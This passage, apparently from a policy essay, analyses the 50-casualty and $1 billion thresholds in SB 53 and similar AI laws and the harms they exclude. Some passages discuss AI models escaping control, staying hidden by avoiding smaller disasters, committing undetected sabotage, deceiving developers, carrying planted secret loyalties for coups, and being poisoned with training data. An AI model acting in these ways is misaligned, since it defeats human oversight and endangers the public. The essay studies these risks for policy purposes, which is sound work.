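The most serious objection to this case is that the laws fix the size of a risk exactly but require only that its probability be "foreseeable and material". The July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection has the same phrase beside the old threshold of 100 casualties. Legislators changed the number, the kinds of damage and the pathways to harm, but not the requirement for probability.

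Labenz gave Bores an example of the problem. If a pandemic like COVID kills 10 million people, a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one amounts to 100 expected deaths. The table compares this example with two invented cases, each of which assumes a single incident, one of the listed pathways and little property damage.

| Event | Probability | Casualties if it happens | Expected casualties | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? |
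|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack on a small building | 1 in 2 | 40 | 20 | No |
| Chemical attack on a station | 1 in 100 | 60 | 0.6 | Only if 1 in 100 is "foreseeable and material" |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 | Only if 1 in 100,000 is "foreseeable and material" |

The casualty figure determines the answer only in the first row. In the third row, the answer depends entirely on the probability, so it makes no difference whether the law uses 50 or 5,000. The number therefore gives the most certainty about modest disasters and the least about pandemics, which are among the dangers that sponsors mention most.

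A court that required a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 would include the station attack and exclude the pandemic, although the pandemic has more than 160 times as many expected casualties. A court could avoid this result by treating a small chance of an enormous harm as material. The definition does not specify whether such a chance is material, but the legislature's findings give that reading some support, since they call for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

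Defenders have two replies. Bores gave the first when Labenz asked how a company could know that it had done enough testing. He said law often relies on what a reasonable person would do because people want both exact instructions and rules that can keep up with the technology. About as many commenters had asked him for more detail as for less. Brookings makes a similar point about SB 1047's switch to "reasonable care". The change probably meant less rigour in safety but more legal certainty, since that standard has hundreds of years of precedent. This reply is sound within limits, but it implies that much of the certainty in these laws has to come from familiar legal words and not from the number.

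The second reply is better, because in a disclosure law the figure only has to define which risks developers must report on. As the Assembly privacy committee explained, SB 53 prescribes no particular standard of safety and requires developers to say whether and how they assess and manage these risks. Suppose a company puts the chance of the pandemic at 1 in 100,000. If the law banned models with a material risk of catastrophe, the release might depend on that estimate. Under SB 53, the company can publish a summary of its assessment, release the model, and let outsiders argue about it. If it is unsure whether the risk is material, it can include the risk anyway with little extra work.

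Sponsors could not have given this reply about SB 1047, because it would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act contained a similar ban when Bores discussed it with Labenz, who suggested keeping the required safety plan but enforcing the reasonableness standard less strictly. Bores answered that the text already reflected many compromises. SB 53 ended up close to Labenz's suggestion. It bans no release but includes an exact casualty figure, while SB 1047 had left "mass casualties" undefined.

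The reply does not cover every part of SB 53. A frontier developer must report a model that deceives it in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", so this duty depends on a judgment about probability. The reply also does not cover the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. In a discussion of the summary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader worried that the ban would encourage companies to avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts. Others pointed out that the act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith and requires large developers to publish their assessments anyway.

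Whistleblowers have the most to lose when the law doesn't state how probable a harm must be. SB 53 protects a safety employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who fears a very unlikely pandemic knows that it would injure more than 50 people, but cannot know whether a court would find the danger substantial. The engineer would be more clearly protected in reporting that the company had broken the act's publication or reporting rules, because the law protects such reports separately.

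## Whether fifty casualties or a billion dollars is a catastrophe

Critics disagree about whether the figures of 50 casualties and one billion dollars are too low or too high. People who study threats to civilisation use far larger numbers. But when the same figures appeared in a federal bill that the AI company Anthropic drafted in 2026, many readers were shocked that so many people would have to be in danger before the government could act.

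The word "catastrophic" is part of the trouble. *What is the worst-case scenario for AI?* (QOSHE, 2025), a Vox article, described catastrophic risks as disasters that could threaten human civilisation at local, national and global levels. Its next paragraph gave SB 53's definition, which could cover an explosion that seriously injured 51 people. The article acknowledged that the term's meaning is "up for debate".

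### Definitions from scholars and AI companies

In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković suggested that a disaster with 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage would be too small to count as a global catastrophe, while one with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses would be large enough. They deliberately left the range between them vague. Their lower figures are 200 times the casualty threshold in the state laws and ten times the dollar threshold.

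The comparison is a little unfair to the legislators, because Bostrom and Ćirković were defining a *global* catastrophe. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people in one country can fall short of their definition and still be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. Their numbers show that 50 casualties is tiny compared with the dangers that worry researchers in this field, but not that a state should ignore anything smaller than a global disaster.

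AI companies' own safety policies are a closer comparison, since they concern the same models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses "severe harm" only for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

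OpenAI has since added a second document with a much lower threshold, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which it publishes to comply with SB 53. The document covers risks of more than 50 fatalities, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. "Fatalities" leaves out the seriously injured, although OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that it manages catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. OpenAI also warns that the older framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

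xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has changed its wording twice. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August of that year, concentrated on requests that risked more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. On December 31, a day before SB 53 took effect, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) quoted the statutory definition in a footnote. The version that xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) put into effect in June describes its main risks in words, borrowing some terms from the European Union's code of practice, and attaches no casualty or dollar figure to them.

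In a footnote, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and that the company handles SB 53's thresholds in separate documents. The policy does give one rough measure of size when it discusses novel chemical and biological weapons, by which it means weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Governments have reported about seven million COVID-19 deaths to the World Health Organization.

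Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* instead sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of "severe harm". Google identifies these levels by working out the main ways a model could cause such harm.

The table compares the definitions for which a ratio can be calculated. Here, "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least 200 billion.

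| Definition | Casualties | Damage | Multiple of the laws' casualty figure | Multiple of the laws' dollar figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | 1 | 1 |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI, preparedness framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | At least 40 | At least 200 |
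| Bostrom and Ćirković, too small to be global | 10,000 deaths | $10 billion | 200 | 10 |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | No figure | About 140,000 | None |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, large enough to be global | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion | 200,000 | 10,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic use the statutory figures to comply with the law, but they set their own priorities using a much larger idea of catastrophe. This is only weak evidence that the statutory figures are too low, because companies have a reason to prefer a high threshold. Their own policies call for expensive safeguards and perhaps a delayed release if a model could cause catastrophic harm, while SB 53 mainly requires an explanation.

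OpenAI's reason for its high threshold deserves more weight. If a company has to treat a chemical attack on one office building as a catastrophe, its staff may have less time to work on preventing pandemics. So far there is little sign of this. Both OpenAI and Anthropic kept their more demanding definitions after SB 53 took effect and wrote separate documents to comply with the law, which meant some extra paperwork.

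### The objection that the figures are too high

Complaints that the thresholds are too high multiplied in October 2026, after Politico published Anthropic's draft bill. The draft reused California's figures to limit when the federal government could have a court block a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) remarked that causing $999 million of damage and killing 49 people apparently "isn't really a problem". According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), critics said the proposal would let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts and put a price on human life.

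The example of 49 deaths could be used to object to any threshold. If the figure were ten, a critic could ask about nine. The example shows that harm just below the line is still terrible, but it gives no reason to prefer one line to another. A government would also still have its other powers if 49 people died. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the figures came directly from California law, and that the draft neither absolved companies of liability nor restricted the government's other tools.

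Some of the anger was about other parts of the draft. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reported that officials would have to show that the danger was imminent and that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called these conditions an "absurdly high bar", and a lower casualty figure would not have removed them.

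A stronger objection is that a power to prevent harm should not need a large minimum. Cimino compared the proposed court orders with the urgent orders available for workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act lets the Secretary of Labor get a temporary restraining order from a federal court without notice. That section covers dangers of death or serious physical harm and sets no minimum number of workers, so the Secretary can act to protect just one. Anthropic's draft would have required a threat to more than 50 people or a billion dollars of property.

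A legislature might reasonably require more harm to be at stake before a court can order a widely used AI model withdrawn than before work on a roof can be stopped. Stopping work on a roof affects one employer for a few days, but withdrawing the model could interrupt the work of millions of people. The legislature would still have to explain why the threshold should be 50 casualties, a number California chose for a law about disclosure.

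Mowshowitz accepts that the figures were always a compromise between worried people, who want them lower, and industry, which wants them higher. He thinks the complaints that they are too high are valid, and were equally valid before the leak. He also thinks the balance of power has since shifted, and that critics can now argue from real examples, such as one involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Earlier, opponents of a lower figure could win by imagining trivial events it might cover.

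Anthropic has moved a little on the thresholds. Cimino wrote that it was probably time to re-evaluate them so that a national standard would be as strong as possible, but he did not suggest a new number. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the company promised to rewrite the draft's wording on overriding state laws, not its thresholds.

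CSIS, which is not a critic of Anthropic, also describes all the American bills as using high casualty or economic thresholds. It contrasts them with the European Union's approach, which covers disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm as well. Its summary gives the casualty figure as 50 to 100 deaths and, like many press reports, leaves out the seriously injured, although counting them would put some disasters over the threshold.

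### The figures beside real disasters

The table compares real events only by size. AI played no part in any of them, so none would meet the laws' definition.

| Event | Dead | Injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 near Buffalo, 2009 | 50 | A few minor injuries on the ground | No, by one |
| Shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, 2016 | 49 | 53 wounded by gunfire | Almost certainly, because of the wounded |
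| Shooting at a Las Vegas music festival, 2017 | 60 | More than 400 wounded by gunfire | Yes |
| Collapse of a block of flats in Surfside, Florida, 2021 | 98 | Several | Yes |
| Collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter in Washington, 2025 | 67 | None | Yes |

The nightclub shooting weakens the objection that 49 deaths would not count. It killed 49 people besides the gunman, but it would have met the casualty threshold if at least two of the 53 wounded had serious injuries. Attacks with guns, bombs or chemicals usually injure many people without killing them. An airliner crash may leave no survivors to add to the count, so the Buffalo crash, which killed 50 people, falls just short.

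Disasters that kill more than 50 people are uncommon but not extraordinary in the United States, which had roughly two a year from 2021 to 2025. Most were storms, floods, wildfires or spells of extreme heat or cold. The accidents and crimes included the Surfside building collapse, the midair collision in Washington and the deaths of 53 migrants in a lorry trailer in San Antonio. The Las Vegas shooting is the only mass shooting in modern American history to have killed more than 50 people. Counting serious injuries as well as deaths would increase the number of disasters that pass 50 each year, but by an uncertain amount, because public counts of the injured often don't separate broken bones from scratches.

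A billion dollars of damage is much more common. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) counted 27 weather and climate disasters in the United States in 2024 that each cost at least a billion dollars. Severe storms, such as outbreaks of hail and tornadoes, accounted for 17 of them. The average for 1980 to 2024 was nine a year after adjusting for inflation. Many of these disasters would be single incidents with a billion dollars of property damage, but not all, because NOAA's totals include some losses that the AI laws might exclude, such as interrupted business, and a storm system can last for days and cross several states.

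By this comparison, the dollar figure looks low and the casualty figure looks moderate. But weather is a poor guide to how rare such losses are when people cause them. The 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168 people and damaged more than 300 buildings. The usual estimate of the damage is about $652 million, or somewhat over $1.3 billion in today's money. An attack could therefore destroy part of a city centre and only just exceed the dollar figure. The laws cover weapons, crimes and models out of control, so attacks are the better comparison, and few attacks cause a billion dollars of physical damage. Cyberattacks differ because their losses can spread across thousands of businesses without any physical damage.

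Past chemical and biological attacks give some support to both sides. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring about 50, a count that includes some of the 14. If the releases on several trains count as one incident, the attack exceeded the casualty threshold by perhaps ten people, even though the sect had trained chemists and a large budget. The anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 closed Senate offices and frightened the country, but they killed five people and made 17 others ill, less than half the number of casualties required. That attack could have met the threshold only through the cost of the cleanup.

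### What fifty lives are worth in dollars

A law with two alternative figures implicitly treats them as roughly equal in importance. One way to check whether they are is to put a dollar value on the casualties. American regulators regularly do this when they compare the cost of a safety rule with the deaths it would prevent. They use the *value of a statistical life*, an estimate based on how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death.

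The Department of Transportation's value for 2024 was $13.7 million. The calculation for 50 deaths is then

50 × $13.7 million = $685 million.

If all fifty casualties are deaths, they are worth about two-thirds of the billion-dollar threshold. It would take 73 deaths to match it. The department updates its value per death each year, but an increase of a few percent would make little difference to this comparison.

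Counting only deaths, the casualty and dollar thresholds are surprisingly close, given that nobody seems to have derived one from the other. Under the earlier version of SB 53, 100 deaths would have been worth $1.37 billion, somewhat more than the $1 billion threshold. Lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 made it worth somewhat less than the dollar threshold, but neither version was badly out of balance.

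The result is much lower if people are seriously injured rather than killed, because the department values an injury as a fraction of a life. It uses a medical scale that ranks "serious" below "severe" and "critical". The next table applies the department's fractions to 50 people.

| Outcome for all 50 people | Fraction of the value of a life | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | $685 million |
| Critical injury | 0.593 | $406 million |
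| Severe injury | 0.266 | $182 million |
| Serious injury | 0.105 | $72 million |

Fifty serious injuries are worth about a fourteenth of the billion-dollar threshold. The AI laws do not define "serious injury", and a court might require something worse than the medical scale does, but on any plausible reading the casualty threshold is easier to reach than the dollar one. The case that the threshold is too high for harm to people is therefore weaker than it seems from the headline number. Raising the casualty figure, lowering the dollar figure or counting an injury as less than a death could make the two measures equivalent.

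Fifty deaths in one attack frighten a country in a way that 50 separate road deaths do not, and the value of a statistical life does not include that fear. The calculation also doesn't account for whether the victims accepted the risk, as a racing driver does, or had no say in it. Both are reasons to value the casualties at more than $685 million, which would bring the figures closer together when most of the victims die. A legislature might also decide that a human life should not be exchangeable for property at all. It could still need two thresholds, but it would have no reason to make them equal.

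### The figures as an early marker

Supporters can concede to the first group of critics that 50 casualties is nowhere near the worst case, and argue that a low threshold may still be useful because it leads companies to look for a danger while it is still small. A model that can help someone poison a railway station may be an early version of one that can help someone start a pandemic. If a company had to consider only risks of 10,000 deaths, it might not study the first model closely enough to predict the second.

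The argument assumes that smaller disasters, or the ability to cause them, come before larger ones. A commenter on LessWrong treated this as the key question in a 2024 discussion of *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*. The bill's threshold was then $500 million, and Anthropic wanted the bill to rely more on holding developers liable after harm occurred. The commenter asked how likely it was that, before a much larger catastrophe, there would be several events that exceeded the threshold but were small enough for the developer to pay for. A company with $5 billion can compensate the victims of $1 billion of damage and has a reason to avoid repeating it. If the first disaster costs $500 billion, the company cannot pay, and it learns only after the catastrophe has happened.

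Past terrorism suggests that smaller events usually come first. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007), Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch studied attacks worldwide since 1968 and found that their frequency falls as a power of the number of victims. For deaths, the exponent is about 2.4, so the number of attacks that kill at least *x* people is proportional to *x* to the power −1.4. Attacks that kill at least 50 people are therefore about 25 times as common as attacks that kill at least 500, because 10 to the power 1.4 is about 25. If AI-assisted attacks followed the same pattern, the first to kill at least 50 people would have only about a 4 percent chance of killing at least 500.

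Small attacks may not come before large ones if attackers use AI. That pattern comes from decades in which the means of attack changed slowly. If models improve quickly, a group that could do nothing in one year might be able to release a dangerous virus in the next, with no smaller attack in between. Because a virus spreads by itself, a small biological disaster could also become a large one within weeks.

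Models that escape human control are a harder case still, because a model trying to avoid detection would have a reason not to cause a medium-sized disaster first, which would alert people to the danger. Anthropic recommends tests to show that models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, and notes that such sabotage would generally go unnoticed. An early marker based on visible casualties would therefore not give warning of such sabotage.

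An October 2026 article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序*, found that no publicly disclosed AI safety incident had reached the figures in Anthropic's draft bill. This is consistent with the hopeful view that the warnings are still to come, but equally consistent with the possibility that the first qualifying event could be enormous.

Tests of what models can do could provide better evidence, and they do not depend on anyone getting hurt. Anthropic distinguishes models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons from models that could replace the rare experts needed to make new ones. OpenAI draws a similar distinction. The lower level gives a useful warning if models reach it well before the higher one and a company's tests detect the change. An interval of two years would allow time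 to improve safeguards and write new laws, but two months might be less time than it takes to release a single model.

It would also help to know what companies do with the warning. If a developer finds that its model could help someone injure 60 people, describes the risk in its framework and continues as before, the figure has led to early detection of the danger and little else. The best support for the argument would be records of companies strengthening safeguards because of such findings, before their models reached the higher level.

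Even then, the early-marker argument would justify a low threshold, but not 50 specifically. Under the pattern Clauset, Young and Gleditsch found, attacks that kill at least ten people are about ten times as common as attacks that kill at least 50, so a threshold of ten would usually give an earlier warning. It would also include many more events that never lead to anything worse. Defenders who use this argument against critics who want a threshold in the thousands therefore also have to explain to the other critics why it should not be lower than 50.

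## Grave harms that have no casualty or dollar count

Some harms, such as a manipulated election or a government that no longer needs its citizens, fall outside these laws wherever the thresholds are set. Critics who worry about these harms think casualties and dollar losses are the wrong measures.

A large survey gives them some support. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the following five years. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading each other's reasons. The five risks they rated most severe included the centralisation of power and false information. Even assuming that governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, they gave five risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Two of these are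 roughly what the state laws cover: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. The other three were environmental harm (12 percent), inequality and unemployment (11 percent) and the centralisation of power (11 percent).

The experts could compare such different risks because the severity scale included written descriptions of harms that it didn't measure in numbers. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". A harm with 51 casualties would be "substantial", two levels below a catastrophe. SB 53 therefore requires a company to assess some harms from the middle of this scale but not every harm at the top.

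The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as averages of expert belief and warn that the severity levels may not match across kinds of harm. Authoritarian lock-in, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition of catastrophe produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The survey's "power centralization" category also included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, a much milder problem than a dictatorship.

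### Which part of the definition excludes each harm

The table shows how the three main tests in SB 53's definition apply to the harms critics mention most. The harms are grouped by the main reason the definition leaves them out.

| Main reason | Harm | Enough casualties or property damage? | Single incident? | Listed pathway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unit | Manipulation of elections or opinion | No | Rarely | No |
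| No unit | Mass surveillance and loss of civil rights | No | No | No |
| No unit | Seizure of power with AI help | Only if violent | Possibly | Not if people direct the model |
| No unit | Gradual loss of human influence | No | No | No |
| Many events | Suicides and psychological harm | Possibly | No | No |
| Many events | Small frauds by an unsupervised model | Possibly | No | Yes |
| Many events | Discrimination | No | No | No |
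| No owner | Damage to ecosystems | Only to property | Sometimes | Rarely |
| No owner | Damage to public knowledge | No | No | No |
| No pathway | Mass job loss | No | No | No |
| No pathway | Accidents | Possibly | Yes | No |

A legislature could cover small frauds or accidents with a short amendment, because small frauds fail only the single-incident rule and accidents fail only the pathway test. Most of the other harms fail at least two tests. Adding "loss of civil rights" alongside the casualty and dollar figures would achieve little if the law still required a single incident and one of the same three pathways.

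### Harms without a unit

Election manipulation is the most familiar example. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested criteria for reporting AI incidents on ten real cases. In one, the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, funded campaigns that used generative AI to mass-produce fake news articles and spread them through websites impersonating real news outlets. Such an article may change a thousand votes or none, but either way no one dies or loses property. The campaign also fits no pathway, because people ran it.

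SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal government activity is a further obstacle to covering surveillance and civil rights harms. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. SB 53 excludes such a programme if it is lawful. Even if a court found it unlawful and the exclusion no longer applied, a cancelled visa is neither a serious injury nor damage to property. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects to the exclusion because lawful government activity can still endanger people, and mentions atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

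A seizure of power is a graver case. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, starts from the fact that anyone who wants to take over a country has so far needed many other people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials can refuse. A leader could remove this check by replacing them with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone inside an AI company could also build a secret loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to later models or to military systems. A third danger is that a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

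A coup of this kind might kill nobody. Even if it killed hundreds, the pathways would probably exclude it, because the model would be following the plotters' instructions. The model might count as evading its developer's control if a rogue employee had planted a secret loyalty in it, but presumably not if the chief executive had ordered the loyalty.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without anyone plotting it or any AI model being hostile. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages as consumers. Governments need taxpayers, as well as police and soldiers, who might refuse an order. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep people in charge will lose out to those that don't.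 Fixing a problem in one part of society can also weaken another part. For example, if a state pays an income to people without jobs, they come to rely on the state when it no longer needs their taxes.

The dollar threshold is particularly unsuited to this harm. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, no property is damaged and the economy grows fast. People may be richer than before, but a shrinking share of the economy responds to what they want. The material contribution requirement is another obstacle. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent or defining event, so a developer could truthfully report that its own model would hardly change the outcome.

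Researchers disagree about how likely gradual disempowerment is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of it assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. That assumption might fail if mass unemployment shrank the market that pays for new models, or if voters elected a government that restricted them. Kulveit and colleagues expect such resistance to weaken, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. The available evidence concerns individuals more than societies. Gomez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude, in which fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to disempower the user, though the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

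### Harms spread over many events

Suicides linked to chatbots can be counted as deaths, but they happen one at a time. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. Not all of them come to harm, and the chatbot did not necessarily cause their distress. But if it contributed to 500 of their deaths in a year, each death would probably count as a separate incident under the single-incident rule. The deaths would also fit none of the pathways, because SB 53's list contains only murder, assault, extortion and theft, and California treats encouraging a suicide as a separate crime.

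At the peak, users of the image generator in xAI's Grok were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, including minors. A full day at that rate would produce about 160,000. The users did not coordinate, so it is hard to divide the images into separate incidents, and humiliation is not clearly a "serious injury".

Fraud shows the effect of the single-incident rule most clearly. Suppose a model working without supervision tricked two million people out of $600 each. The total would be $1.2 billion, and theft by false pretense is on the list of pathways. The definition would still exclude the losses unless a court treated all two million thefts as one incident. Such fraud is plausible, since the experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed rated finance and insurance as highly vulnerable to AI-enabled fraud and scams.

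Discrimination also accumulates case by case. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit against Workday, which makes hiring software, to go ahead as a nationwide collective action for job applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its tools discriminate. If the claim is right, many people lost a fair chance at a job. But a lost chance is not property in the ordinary sense, and screening applicants is not one of the pathways in SB 53. The law also would not apply unless a frontier model did the screening.

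### Damage to things that nobody owns

SB 53 counts damage to "tangible or intangible property", which suggests that somebody has to own what the model damages. Governments own many forests and harbours, so a chemical attack that ruined a public harbour could count. The disappearance of a wild insect species probably could not count unless it also reduced somebody's harvest.

Ownership is only one of the obstacles to counting most environmental harm from AI towards these thresholds. One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues expected large models and their data centres to keep consuming energy and putting pressure on resources. That damage builds up over years without an incident, and running a data centre is not one of the pathways to harm that the legislation covers.

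No one owns public knowledge either. Gomez and colleagues describe the Pravda network, more than 280 websites with links to the GRU that published Kremlin-aligned disinformation so that AI companies would collect it as training data. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's stories 33 percent of the time. NewsGuard asked about stories the network was already spreading, so people with ordinary questions would see them much less often. But even a much lower rate would make chatbots less reliable for millions of people, and no one could sue over an inaccurate answer as they could over a stolen patent.

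### Harms outside the listed pathways

Mass job loss would be easy to count. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) measures severity by displaced jobs as well as by deaths and dollars. SB 53 excludes job loss for other reasons. A worker's future wages are not clearly property, and the losses would come from thousands of separate decisions by employers. Most importantly, a model that replaces an accountant at the employer's request has not committed a crime or escaped anyone's control.

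Accidents are a stranger omission, because they can cause exactly the harm that the figures measure. Suppose a frontier model miscalculates drug doses across a hospital network and 60 patients die overnight. More than 50 people have died in what looks like one incident, but the model did not help with a weapon, evade control, or commit murder or assault. Murder and assault both require more than a mistake. A person who killed through gross carelessness might be guilty of manslaughter, but SB 53 does not list that crime.

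Ordinary errors have already caused serious failures. Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. No model had escaped, and the researchers did no damage, but Gomez and colleagues judged that criminals could have done a great deal. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) lists misconfiguration, design flaws and failures of oversight among the causes of AI incidents in telecoms and power networks. A law that covers only weapons, crimes and model escapes would not cover a disaster that began with one of these errors.

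The pathways exclude accidents because the definition would otherwise cover every frontier model that a customer connects to a chemical plant or an air traffic system, even though the model's developer may know nothing about that plant or system. A hospital, its software supplier and its regulator are better placed to check a dosing system than the company that trained the underlying model. This argument is weaker when the fault is in the model itself and appears in many hospitals at once.

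### Whether other laws fill the gaps

Wiener accepts that SB 53 leaves out some harms people worry about. In an October 2025 interview (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, *Scaling Laws*, 2025), he mentioned discrimination, rapid job loss and chatbots that try to persuade a child to commit suicide, besides the catastrophic risks his bill addresses. He said colleagues, including Senator Steve Padilla, were also working on AI.

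California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, regardless of how many other people were harmed.

A bill can set a casualty threshold for disasters and also protect individuals. Illinois legislators considered one that did both, SB 3261, which Anthropic supported and which Munis (2026) describes in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. The bill used the familiar casualty figure in its definition of catastrophic risk. It also required a published child-protection plan and made developers liable if a model caused even one child severe emotional distress, bodily injury or death. SB 3444, the rival bill that OpenAI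 supported, had no such provision. Illinois enacted SB 315 instead.

For harms that affect people one by one, pointing to other laws is a fairly good reply. The applicants suing Workday rely on a 1967 federal law against age discrimination, and fraud is a crime whether or not it involves a model. These laws have gaps, but lowering or rewording a catastrophe threshold would be a roundabout way to fill them.

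A second reply is that a law need not do everything. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said that SB 53 would not address most people's biggest concerns about AI. That is true, but it criticizes the legislature's priorities more than the definition. A nuclear safety law does not fail because it ignores road accidents, as long as somebody is dealing with them.

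The third reply concerns vagueness. Wharton reports that industry representatives already complain that SB 53 defines catastrophic risk too broadly. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* calls existing phrases such as "loss of control" and "no meaningful human oversight" vague, and warns that an employee facing dismissal could use them to win a court order delaying the dismissal for months. If "harm to democracy" were added, almost any dispute over a chatbot's political answers might qualify. Gomez and colleagues, who want broader criteria, see the same difficulty in the European Union's duty to report certain violations of fundamental rights. Before a developer could apply that duty, someone would have to list the relevant obligations, decide what violates each one, and find signs of a violation in the developer's own data.

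All three replies are weaker for harms that can't be counted in deaths or dollars, because few other laws cover them. California enacted several of the bills that Wiener had listed in defence of SB 1047's narrow focus, but in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of the state's laws on deceptive election content. Laws against rebellion and election fraud apply to anyone who seizes power, but they are enforced by courts and police that a successful plotter would control. No law deals specifically with gradual disempowerment, though tax, labour and competition law all affect it.

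The argument that a law need not do everything also assumes that legislators can return to the problem later. They can do that for job losses or biased hiring software, but after a coup there may be no legislature. Kulveit and colleagues fear that in the gradual case, voters would lose the power to make legislators act.

SB 53 should not necessarily cover every such harm. The act makes a developer assess what its own model might do, which suits some of these harms much better than others. A developer cannot assess whether the whole economy will stop needing people, but it can check a model for secret loyalties and decide who may use its strongest systems and who watches them. Davidson and colleagues recommend measures of this kind, including audits for secret loyalties. The case for adding the seizure of power to a law like SB 53 is therefore strong, while gradual disempowerment needs a different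 policy.

Vagueness is also less of a problem for the seizure of power, because a legislature could name specific acts instead of describing a harm. It could, for example, treat the discovery of a hidden loyalty in a frontier model as a reportable event, without a casualty figure or a judgment about democracy. Public health law works this way for some diseases. Gomez and colleagues note that World Health Organization rules require a country to report any occurrence of smallpox, however few people have it.

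Whistleblowers would benefit most. Wiener told interviewers that older law protects employees only when they report a violation of the law, whereas SB 53 also protects those who report a danger. But to be protected, an engineer who found that a model secretly favoured the company's chief executive would have to show either that this broke a law or that the danger resulted from a catastrophic risk.

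### Proposals for other criteria

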